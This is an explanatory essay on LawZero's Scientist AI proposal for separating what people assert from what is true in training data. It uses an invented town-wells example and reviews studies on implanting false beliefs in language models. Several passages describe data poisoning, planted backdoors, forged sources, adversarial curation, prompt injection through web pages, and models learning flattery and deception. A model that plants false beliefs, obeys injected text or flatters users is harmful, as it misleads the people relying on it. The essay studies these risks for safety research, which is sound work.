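# Separating what people assert from what is true in learned world models

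## What people say and what is true: the problem and the proposal

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model of what the world is like and how it works that gives the probability that a given statement is true. Researchers who want such a model to have broad knowledge must build it largely from text, which records what people chose to say. Much of that text is accurate, but some is mistaken or out of date, and some was written to please, sell or mislead. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose earlier work helped found modern deep learning, leads a research programme called Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The programme treats each text as evidence that somebody said something and leaves open whether it was true.

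### What a model learns from predicting the next word

Developers today first train a language model on a huge body of text, adjusting it passage by passage so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. This training doesn't check whether the text is true. If Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, a model scores well on that passage by giving his words a high probability.

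In *The Scientist AI*, a short essay from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace two problems to training models to predict what people write. People write with purposes, so the model also learns the patterns they use to persuade, entertain or coordinate. People also make false claims, and the model learns to reproduce confident claims whether or not they are true. It learns flattery and lies the same way it learns honest errors. For example, if a courtier would flatter the king, the best prediction of the courtier's words is flattery.

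In a later stage of training, developers ask people to rate the model's answers and then adjust the model towards answers that rate well. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described the result as a model that gives the responses people are most likely to say they like. An answer that shares the rater's mistake may well rate higher than one that corrects it. This is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear or already believe.

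A language model still learns something about the truth. Fornasiere and colleagues grant that the written record captures a great deal about how the world works. When the truth affects what people write, a model can learn about it by predicting text. Tide tables, for example, would be different if the Moon had another orbit, so a model that predicts them well has to capture something about the tides. Where the facts don't affect the wording, learning to predict text doesn't push the model to track them. Even where the model does track the facts, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that its probabilities concern which words will follow, not whether the claim in those words is true.

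Bengio goes further, telling 80,000 Hours that one can only ask an ordinary language model whether a person would respond in a particular way, though the prompt can specify which person. That is a fair description of next-word training alone. Rewarding correct answers pushes models towards the truth on questions that developers can check, so his objection is strongest on questions nobody can check.

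### A town, its wells and Bayes' rule

An invented case illustrates the difference with numbers. A town draws its drinking water from twelve wells. The utility that runs them says all the water is safe to drink, but an inspector has called the water from several wells unsafe. Residents complain online, some about the taste and some about illness. A laboratory has tested four of the wells. For the other eight, including well nine, there is only what people have said.

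Suppose the training text contains a hundred sentences beginning "The water from well nine is". Seventy come from the utility's leaflets and end in "safe", and thirty come from the inspector and the residents and end in "unsafe". A model that fits this text perfectly, but isn't told who is speaking, gives "safe" a probability of 0.70. If something poisoned the well tomorrow and nobody noticed, the text would stay the same, so the model would still give "safe" a probability of 0.70.

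Whether the water is safe is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that one has to infer from other things. Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for doing so. It starts from a prior, the probability before the evidence comes in, and ends with a posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account:

P(safe | statement) = P(statement | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(statement | safe) × P(safe) + P(statement | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

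The vertical bar means "given". Say that four in five wells in the region are safe, so the prior is 0.80. Say also that the utility would call a safe well safe 98 per cent of the time and an unsafe one safe 80 per cent of the time. After the utility's statement the probability that well nine is safe is 0.98 × 0.80 ÷ (0.98 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20), or 0.83. The statement has barely moved it, because the utility would probably have said the same either way. The inspector's word and one resident's complaint then come in by the same rule:

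| Evidence, in order | How likely if the water is safe | How likely if it is unsafe | Probability of "safe" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | 0.80 |
| The utility says "safe" | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| The inspector says "unsafe" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| A resident complains | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

The weight of the evidence in each row depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The inspector's verdict is fourteen times as likely for an unsafe well as for a safe one (0.70 ÷ 0.05), and it outweighs everything else in the table.

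The share of sentences that say "safe" is 0.70, but the probability that the water is safe is 0.19. That probability is only as reliable as its inputs. With a prior of 0.50 instead of 0.80, the same three statements would give a probability of 0.06. The table also assumes that, given the state of the water, the three speakers reach their judgments independently. If the inspector had only read the residents' posts, the last two rows would count the same evidence twice.

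We also have to estimate the likelihoods. The tested wells help, because we can compare what the utility and the inspector said about them with what the laboratory found. Each test result is an anchor, a statement whose truth we know independently of the sources. Four anchors would give a very rough estimate.

### The proposal in outline

Scientist AI is an attempt to have a neural network do this sort of reckoning for any statement in ordinary language. The fullest account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The method begins with contextualization, which rewrites the training data to mark each record either as an observed fact or as a communication act, meaning a record that a given source said something at a given time and place. "The utility stated in its March leaflet that the water from well nine is safe" can go into the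 data as true, because the utility did state it. Whether the water is safe stays a latent variable.

Statements about the world itself have a separate form, the factual syntax. The designers use it for verified observations, hypotheses and users' questions to the model. To ask about the well, a user writes "the water from well nine is safe" in this syntax, with no speaker attached, and gets back a probability.

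The Predictor gives the probability. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of P_n(y | x). P_n is the posterior that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior and conditioning on all n records in the dataset. In LawZero's example, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

Another component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes, in natural language, for the observations in the data. For the leaflet, it might propose that the water is safe, that the utility has never tested the well, or that closing the well would cost a great deal. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to these statements. Bengio and colleagues require that the candidate causes always include the truth of the claim, because verified facts are scarce outside mathematics and the sciences. In history or psychology,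 nearly all the evidence consists of things people said, so without this rule the Predictor would get little practice at judging whether claims in these fields are true.

Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the intended benefit by imagining an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on it in the ordinary way would say the same, and every further copy would make the fault harder to repair. They argue that with contextualized data, each copy teaches the model more about the people who say such things without necessarily making it agree with them. A Bayesian reasoner could still come to believe the copies even if they were marked as speech, since a thousand people saying the same thing would be strong evidence if each had looked into it separately. The copies do no harm only if the model finds a better explanation for them, and Bengio said on 80,000 Hours that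 it would. A group with a shared false belief accounts for the posts and also fits everything else on record about the planet.

Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "honest" in a narrow sense. Its outputs are calibrated (about seven in ten statements given a probability of 0.7 turn out true) and are not shaped by any preference about what happens next. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data, a poor prior or too little computing power.

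### From eliciting latent knowledge to Scientist AI

The proposal responds in part to an older problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 report. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows about things its questioners cannot check. A model trained to answer questions might be a direct reporter, which answers with what it takes to be true, or a human simulator, which answers with what a human judge would believe or accept. If developers train on questions about the four tested wells, where the judges have the laboratory's results, both kinds of model give the same answers and earn the same score. They may give different answers about well nine, where nobody can tell which kind is answering.

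Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published the first long statement of the plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It proposed combining a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted the system to explain human behaviour scientifically, not imitate it, and they made the case without equations. LawZero opened in June 2025.

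By November 2025 the focus had shifted to how the data is treated. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a "truthification pipeline" that turns "X" into "someone wrote X" unless its designers are sure of X. He claimed that, given enough data and computing power, such a system might not state everything it could work out, but people could rely on what it stated with high confidence. He did not claim to have solved ELK. In March 2026 the essay by Fornasiere and colleagues gave the pipeline its present name, contextualization, and described the design for non-mathematical readers. The paper on the disinterested Predictor followed in mid-2026, and its 14 July version contains definitions, requirements and proofs.

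Much of that paper concerns the related question of whether training could produce a Predictor with goals of its own. It proposes allowing no training signal that depends on what happens after the system gives its predictions. That argument relies on the contextualized data but is separate from it, since a system with no goals could still mistake what people say for what is true.

### How far the work has got

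The public work is mainly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization only as a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm. They say two of its main premises still need empirical testing. The first is that factual explanations will prevail because they account for many statements at once. The second is that the factual syntax will carry over to subjects where the data contain few verified facts. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the paper as a formal case resting on assumptions and mentions experiments that the team proposes to run.

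The engineering is less advanced than the theory. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in the spring of 2026 that the plan was to start with a "scrappy" system for which the mathematical guarantees would probably not hold. He wanted to show on small or fine-tuned models that honesty improves without a loss of capability. The paper's design starts from a network with random weights rather than an existing language model, so results from fine-tuned models would be indirect evidence about it.

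On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported plans for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

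By November 2026, LawZero was aiming to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems as the first use, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted its research towards shorter-term goals because he now expects things to go wrong sooner than he had thought (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

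### What a working system has to get right

Between the outline and a system that can say something useful about well nine lie a number of steps, roughly in this order:

1. Mark the data, deciding which records are observations, such as the laboratory's results, and which are things someone said.
2. Find out whether such labels change what a language model comes to believe.
3. Work out why a speaker said something: the utility may have tested the well or may only want to avoid a panic.
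4. Estimate how reliable each source is when the utility and the inspector disagree.
5. Recover the truth when many sources share one error, as when forty residents repeat a single rumour.
6. Train the model to treat the state of the water as one cause of what people say about it.
7. Cope with the fact that nobody can settle a speaker's beliefs and meanings separately. By "safe" the utility may mean "within the legal limit", and a resident may mean "fit for a baby".
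8. Fix what the question "is the water safe?" asks of the model.
9. Establish, by argument and by experiment, whether the answers report the truth or only what people would accept as true.
10. Test whether the method removes the flattery and deception that models otherwise pick up from human text.

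## Marking each item of training data as an observation or as something someone said

Contextualization starts with the same raw text that developers use for ordinary language models and marks each item as either an observation or something someone said. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a neural network should be able to distinguish the two marks very easily.

The rule for choosing the mark has become more exact over time. In the October slides *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) wrote verified facts as "X is true" and opinions as "someone wrote X". By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had a definition in which the mark depends on how the designers obtained the statement, not on whether its content is an opinion. An expert's correct claim and a crank's theory get the same mark if both entered the dataset as things somebody wrote.

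### Two kinds of record

A record, in their terms, is a statement that the designers have observed to be true. A dataset is contextualized when the wording of every record marks it as exactly one of these:

- A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a statement that someone has proved.
- A communication act states that a named agent uttered something. It carries the source, the venue and the time, and it may also identify the utterance as a claim about the world.

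Anything that isn't a measurement, a computation or a proof counts as a communication act by default. The Predictor may train only on contextualized data. This is one reason the designers don't start from an existing language model, which has already trained on a lot of unmarked text.

The marking is strict because the ideal posterior that the Predictor approximates gives every record in the dataset a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. That is right for a record of what the utility's leaflet stated, but not for the leaflet's claim, which may be false.

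### Rewriting ordinary sentences

The system handles only statements that are true or false of the world, and a lot of text doesn't consist of such statements. Attributing the text to a speaker usually turns it into one. The first four rows below follow examples from Bengio and colleagues, and the other three apply their rule to invented cases.

| Text or data as found | Record after rewriting | Kind | What stays open |
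|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Communication act | Why he said it |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" | Communication act | Whether he prefers red |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" | The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated this in 2025 | Communication act | Whether the Earth does so |
| "Torture is wrong" | Agent A said "torture is wrong" | Communication act | Whether such a sentence can be true, and if so whether it is |
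| A table of lead levels in a journal article | The researchers reported these levels in this journal in 2024 | Communication act | Whether the water contained that much lead |
| "The water from well nine is safe" | The utility stated this in its March leaflet | Communication act | Whether the water is safe |
| A reading from the town laboratory's instrument | The instrument read 4 micrograms of lead per litre for sample 3 on 3 March | Factual observation | Whether the water is safe to drink |

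The Flat Earth row shows why the designers don't sort by content. The figure of 9.8 is correct for the acceleration of a falling object near the ground, and only the explanation is wrong. The record keeps the whole sentence and leaves the claim as a hypothesis. The Predictor should give that hypothesis a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data.

It's easy to write a record that goes beyond what was observed, as the designers' own examples show. Bengio and colleagues rewrite the remark about red in two ways, once as "Yoshua Bengio said" and once as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Only the first is safe to treat as observed, because he might have said it to please a child, and the paper itself lists people's thoughts and beliefs among the things nobody can observe. Fornasiere and colleagues replace the contestable statement that Newton's laws govern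 a satellite's motion with the statement that the engineering team, in its report, calculated the trajectory using Newtonian mechanics. But the dataset contains only the team's account of its method. The example still shows why it's useful to keep the source, because if the satellite drifts off course, the record helps to explain the team's mistake.

The definition also covers text that nobody meant as a claim. If a novelist writes "the well was poisoned", the process should record that the novelist wrote those words in a novel, and shouldn't treat them as a claim about any real well. LawZero's public summary of the distinction, between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true", left out jokes, fiction and greetings.

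Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data this way loses no information, because the records contain the original words plus who said them and when. A good enough Predictor could therefore, in principle, still recover the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model. They describe this as an engineering requirement and haven't yet tested it.

### What counts as a verified fact

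The people who build the pipeline decide which statements go in as facts. In his November 2025 talk, Bengio said they would decide by the source of the data. He counted proven theorems as facts, and tweets and claims in scientific papers as things people say.

Suppose a journal article contains a table of lead levels in sixty wells. People filled the bottles, ran the instrument and typed in the numbers, and they may have dropped a few odd results. A program that reads the article has observed only that the researchers published the table, so the readings go in as the researchers' claims. If the laboratory sent its instrument logs directly to the dataset, the readings could go in as observations.

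This fits poorly with the rest of the plan. Bengio and colleagues expect the factual records to include observations from medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. Outsiders learn of most medical observations from published reports, so somebody has to decide when a report is good enough to count as the measurement itself. Replication may be the intended test, but the paper doesn't specify how many replications are enough or who checks them.

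Even a reading straight from the instrument needs careful wording. If an assistant swapped two bottles, "The instrument read 4 micrograms per litre for sample 3" is still true, but "The water in well three contains 4 micrograms per litre" may be false. The narrower statement is safer, but it is also close to a witness's report, with the instrument as the witness. It differs from the inspector's word in that the designers are prepared to vouch for the instrument.

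Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact in factual syntax, but it doesn't fit their own definition of a fact. Nobody measured it directly, and it is neither a computation nor a theorem. Astronomers inferred it from many measurements. Elsewhere the paper treats communicated scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system can weigh rival theories without having to accept the current consensus.

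The section on statements allows an exception to the definition, letting the designers treat some scientific statements as facts. This is harmless for the Earth's orbit, but a medieval astronomer using the same exception would have entered Ptolemy's system as a fact, and no later observation could have corrected it. Under the literal definition, the designers would enter the recorded positions of the planets and leave the Predictor to infer the orbit. With so much evidence, the Predictor should still give the orbit a probability very near 1, so following the definition literally would lose almost nothing.

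Under either interpretation, very little of the data is written in factual syntax. If the town's file held a hundred sentences about each of its twelve wells and one laboratory reading for each of the four wells tested, about one record in three hundred would be in factual syntax.

The shortage of factual records is also uneven. Developers can run programs and check proofs in any quantity, so the records will lean towards mathematics and code. In other subjects, the designers rely on a rule, applied through training rather than labels, that a claim's truth is always one possible cause of someone making it. Experiments are needed to show whether labels alone change what a model believes.

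### Opinions and moral claims

Bengio and colleagues also answer an objection from philosophy. Some philosophers hold that moral claims are true or false, just as claims about wells are. Others, the non-cognitivists, hold that a sentence such as "torture is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. The objection is that a procedure that sorts all text by its relation to the truth must side with one of these views.

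They reply that recording a claim as something someone said doesn't mean taking a side on it. "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true if A said it and false if A didn't, and both sides agree on that. The same applies to disputed claims about history or economics.

This works for recording what was said, but the same question arises when deciding whether the communication act should also identify the utterance as a claim about the world. The training rules require the model to assign a probability to torture being wrong if the process identifies "torture is wrong" as such a claim, but not if it treats the sentence as an expression of preference, like the remark about red. Somebody has to choose between these treatments, and that choice is the philosophical commitment the objection was about.

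The same choice arises in more ordinary cases. A resident who writes that the water from well nine is disgusting may be complaining about the taste or reporting contamination.

Bengio and colleagues restrict their accuracy argument to statements that have a definite truth value. They say that even if moral questions have true answers, the system is no more guaranteed to converge on them than human scientists are. A user who wants a more reliable answer can instead ask a related factual question, such as whether most residents think it is wrong to sell the water.

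### When a label is wrong

The two possible labelling mistakes have very different consequences. Suppose the utility's sentence "The water from well nine is safe" is wrongly marked as an observation. The probability that the water is safe is then 1. When the inspector calls the well unsafe, Bayes' rule gives 1 × 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.70), which is still 1, and the resident's complaint leaves it there. When the sentence was correctly marked as the utility's claim, the same evidence lowered the probability to 0.19. A real Predictor's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1, so training would push it toward certainty without reaching it.

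The opposite mistake is to mark a sound laboratory result as a report. Suppose the laboratory gives the wrong verdict once in a hundred times and reports that well three is unsafe. Starting from the regional figure of 0.80, the probability that well three is safe falls to 0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.20), or 0.04. If the verdict had been entered as a fact, the probability would have been 0. The difference hardly matters for one well, which is a good reason to make communication acts the default. Marking every result as a report would do more harm, because it would leave no facts against which to estimate how often the utility, the inspector or the laboratory is wrong.

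Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may introduce rare errors. They recommend data-quality checks to flag suspicious observations, and greater uncertainty or abstention where safety is at stake. These safeguards depend mostly on the checks, because a posterior that treats a record as certain doesn't reflect any doubt about that record, so any caution has to come from outside the calculation.

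If two factual records contradicted each other, a prior that ruled out contradictions would give the dataset a probability of zero. The paper defines the posterior only where that probability is positive, so the posterior that training aims for would not exist. Training would presumably still reach some compromise, but the theory doesn't describe it.

### Unknown authors and forged sources

The definition calls for a named agent, but much of the text on the internet has none. Bengio accepted a looser form in his talk, "a statement found on this website at this date", and he told 80,000 Hours that the data would include who, when and where if the designers had those details. The looser form is still a true record, but it gives the model less information for judging how far to trust the source. For example, the model can't use the inspector's record of accuracy to judge a post attributed only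 to "wellwatcher88", even if the inspector wrote it.

Second-hand speech needs similar care. If the local newspaper reports that the inspector called well nine unsafe, the pipeline should mark only the newspaper's words as an observation. The inspector probably did say so, but that is a further claim, and the pipeline should treat it as uncertain like any other.

Forgery does more damage because it makes the record false. Suppose someone publishes a fake web page in which the inspector declares well nine safe, and the pipeline records that the inspector said so. Suppose also that a real inspector would call a safe well safe 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one safe 30 per cent of the time. The probability that the well is safe was 0.83 after the utility's leaflet, and the fake page raises it to 0.94.

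A more cautious record would state only that these words appeared on a page bearing the inspector's name. If half of such pages were forgeries that always read "safe", the probability would rise only to 0.88. This smaller rise is reasonable because the page might be real. A record should therefore include only the details about the source that someone has checked.

An audience member at the talk told Bengio that an adversary who knew about the method could manipulate it to plant backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) or poison the data. Bengio answered that the designers would use factual syntax only for statements they knew were true, and that they would have to secure the pipeline so that text attributed to a web page really came from that page.

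That protects the path from the page to the dataset but doesn't establish who wrote the page, so the fake inspector's notice would pass the check. Bengio also said that current models confuse data with instructions. If a web page contains an order to the AI, a contextualized system receives it as something somebody wrote and has no reason to obey it.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a poisoned record is evidence that some source made a statement, and that the model still has to weigh the claim in it against other explanations. They don't claim that this protects against attacks that systematically distort the training data or that target the program doing the marking.

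Someone could also mislead the system with true, correctly marked records, by collecting the utility's leaflets and leaving out the inspector's reports. The mathematics leaves some room for dealing with this, because the model is meant to explain which statements were collected as well as the statements themselves. The paper requires that nobody curate the data adversarially, describes such an attack as difficult, and leaves defences against it out of scope.

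### What an algorithm would have to do

Bengio and colleagues describe what the marked data should look like but don't give a finished algorithm for producing it. They expect the process to be automatic, since no team could mark the internet by hand.

One post on the town's online forum reads, "It made the kids ill again yesterday. Still 'safe', apparently." To turn this into statements about the world, a program has to identify "it" as the water from well nine and "yesterday" as 5 March. It also has to recognize that the quotation marks around "safe" mock the utility. A program that missed the sarcasm would record that the resident called the water safe.

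The program could avoid the risk by recording only that a user posted these exact words on 6 March. That record is almost certainly true, but the Predictor still has to interpret the words. The training rule that makes the model assess whether a claim is true can't operate until something has identified the claim.

Small error rates matter in large datasets. If one record in ten thousand were bad, a dataset of ten billion records would contain a million false ones, each entered as certain. Bengio and colleagues give no target for the error rate, and their future work includes testing measures for contextualization.

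## Whether source labels change what a language model comes to believe

Contextualization adds a source label to every record, but a neural network processes the label as more text. A network that trains on "The utility stated in its March leaflet that the water from well nine is safe" could learn what the utility says, or it could learn that the water is safe. Ordinary next-word training on this sentence doesn't favor either, because a model that gives the final word a probability of 0.98 has a loss of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, on that word in both cases. The difference affects the loss only on other text that depends on the water itself, such as a hospital's admission figures.

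Researchers have mostly studied this by fine-tuning a model, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts, and then asking it about the claims in those texts. "Belief" is shorthand here. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post on measuring such changes, argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. The choice of test matters because a model may repeat a claim when asked directly but ignore it when a task depends on it.

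### Tags that a model learns to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) created two sources with no reputation. They used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. Each definition linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and opened with a tag of six random characters.

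The first stage of training used definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about them. The answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and never with definitions that had the other. For example, if a definition with the unreliable tag identified "abc" as Socrates, the answer to a question about where abc had lived might be the United Kingdom. The second stage used only definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, and nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

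Over 20 runs, the model still answered questions better about new aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for. They also found a weaker effect in a small network that they trained from random weights on a toy task about numbers.

This is the most encouraging result for the proposal, because the model learned from the data which label was reliable. The answers served as anchors, like the laboratory's results for the four tested wells, but there were far more of them. Each tag covered about 1,000 people in the first stage, with five training answers per person, or about 5,000 checks on each source.

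Some of the other results are less encouraging:

- The model partly absorbed the unreliable definitions even in the first stage, where doing so made its answers slightly worse.
- When the tags were right about reliability only 95 per cent of the time, the model went more by the tag than by the answers it had trained on. A model like this might believe a usually accurate inspector about a well even if its other data showed that the inspector was wrong.
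- On the direct questions, the model did better with definitions under a brand-new tag than with those under the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the order reversed when they ran both stages together.
- In a separate run, they skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country.

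The last result suggests that a model can learn from "abc is not Curie" to associate abc with Curie.

### Web addresses as labels

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already trained on a large part of the internet. Experiments that add labels during pretraining (the original training) come closer to the proposal, but they have not measured whether the model believes false claims.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic data that mixed useful knowledge with junk. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. When they put a special token in front of every useful passage, much like putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, the reduction was only a factor of 2. Nobody told the models which token marked the useful data. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, "useful" here meant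 that the subject came up often, not that the statements agreed with other evidence. So the label affected what the models stored, but the experiment didn't test whether it helped them distinguish true claims from false ones.

The 2025 experiments moved to real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the source's domain name at the top of each document for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the finished model would work without it. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained labels sped up training but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. A model given both the web address and a detailed quality score learned faster at first but ended up about level with a model trained without labels.

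*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used texts generated from formal grammars, so the researchers knew the hidden properties of every text. Training with labels made the models worse at inferring those properties from a short passage. If that carries over to ordinary text, a network that almost always sees a source's name would get less practice at judging a text without one, and might do badly on anonymous posts like the one by "wellwatcher88".

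### False documents with a warning at the top

A more direct test is to train a model on documents that make a false claim and also say it is false, then check whether the model believes it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, as part of a larger study of implanted facts. They used a language model to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all supported one false claim. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on a mixture of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

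They repeated this for 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tested whether a model used the claim as well as whether it repeated it. For example, after training a model on documents saying that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also told models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. The implanted facts mostly survived, except for the most absurd ones.

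Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the documents. One version opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and had been put in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings reduced belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognized that the documents were false.

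This is a serious problem for labels in ordinary training. "The utility stated that" is a much weaker signal than "somebody planted this to deceive you", and the claim that well nine is safe is plausible, like the claims for which the warnings failed. The warnings worked best where the model already had strong contrary knowledge, which an untrained network doesn't have.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. Citing well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all made no difference to belief, but replacing technical language with lay terms lowered it on some tests. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the inspector's word counted for far more than the resident's. The test may have missed some effect of credibility, though. In their main set-up, belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so 40,000 may have been enough to convince the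 model whoever they cited. Credibility could still affect how quickly a model absorbs a claim.

A claim in a single leaflet is unlikely to take hold this way, but a popular myth can easily appear in 10,000 documents. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the implanting technique didn't make it more resistant either.

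### Attribution and pretence

Contextualization names who made a claim instead of marking the claim false, and some evidence suggests that this reduces belief more than a plain denial does. *gabeorosan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning runs that used different framings of about the same length. A plain statement that the document was false had little effect on what the models believed. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert call it false, significantly reduced belief. These are one person's informal experiments, but they fit the idea that models respond better to cues that resemble ordinary text.

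A fiction author's name also carries information from pretraining, namely that the person writes fiction. The name of a town's water utility carries much less information, and to an untrained network every name is as meaningless as the random tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

Slocum and colleagues found one framing that did prevent belief. They trained a model on conversations that opened with a false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction and asked the usual questions, the model no longer held the false belief. One explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the false answers, so the model could predict them without changing what it took to be true. That would support the proposal to have the model explain statements by their causes. But the longer warning also contained a summary of the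 false story, and it offered little protection. The pretence test also used conversations instead of documents, so the framing wasn't the only difference.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) makes such results harder to interpret from answers alone. It compared models fine-tuned on instructions to assert a false fact and never admit that it is false with models fine-tuned on descriptions of a world where the fact is true. All of them asserted the false fact on new questions, so a test that only collects answers would count them all as having absorbed it. But they differed in how strongly they still ranked the true version above the false one internally.

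### Labels at the time of the question

Reading a label in a question is a different task from learning under one, but models are uneven at that too. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source, and described the source as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The table gives its measure of how often the wrong answer misled each model:

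| Model family | Source "20% reliable" | Source "50% reliable" | Source "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to a source's stated reliability, while Qwen followed a source about equally often whether it was described as usually wrong or nearly always right. According to the study, these figures don't show how much each model should have trusted the source, since that also depends on how sure the model was of its own answer.

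Developers can train a model to respond to a marker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept any text placed between tags reserved for facts. The researchers then put false facts between the tags and argued against them. After two rebuttals, the trained models still held the false fact in 47 to 55 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. The test covered 80 facts, with four conversations for each.

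This is evidence that a form of words can come to mean "treat this as true", which the proposal's factual syntax requires. It also shows the harm a wrong label can do, because the trained models defended false claims that carried the tags. A measurement of the models' internal states indicated that the training also made them less likely to represent untagged false statements in the prompt as false. A Predictor that learned to accept factual records in this way might become too ready to accept records without the factual syntax.

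### How the proposed training differs

The experiments with implanted facts used ordinary training, and almost all the training data about the claim supported it, so the model faced no penalty for believing it. The Scientist AI design adds a penalty, because the probability that the Predictor gives to a claim has to fit everything else in the data. Bengio and colleagues write that the meaning of a claim in factual syntax must be anchored "by the broader pattern of contextualized evidence, not by surface wording alone".

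The experiments are therefore evidence against a simpler version of the plan, in which developers label the data and train as usual. They are weaker evidence against the full design, which nobody has yet tested, but they do mean that it would have to rely mostly on the new training objective. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that contextualization itself prevents the Predictor from treating repeated claims as ground truth, but the warnings in Slocum and colleagues' documents didn't have that effect.

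Starting from an untrained network could help or hurt. A pretrained model has seen a vast amount of text with unlabelled claims, and it may have learned to take in a document's content regardless of the heading. A network that sees labels from the first step has no such habit to overcome, but it has to learn what the labels mean from the small share of records that are verified facts.

To find out how much the labels contribute, researchers would need at least three models trained on the same documents: one with ordinary training on plain text, one with ordinary training on labelled text, and one with the new objective on labelled text. If they left the laboratory's results for some wells out of the training data, they could ask each model about those wells and compare its answers with the results.

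## Working out why a speaker said something

A label records who made a claim but not why, and the strength of the claim as evidence depends on the reason. The state of the world affects what a speaker believes, and the speaker's beliefs and desires affect what they say. A system therefore has to work backwards from the statement to infer the reasons for it. Bengio and colleagues also rule out causes dated later than their effects, so a leaflet printed in March can't explain what the water was like in February.

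### From the water to the leaflet

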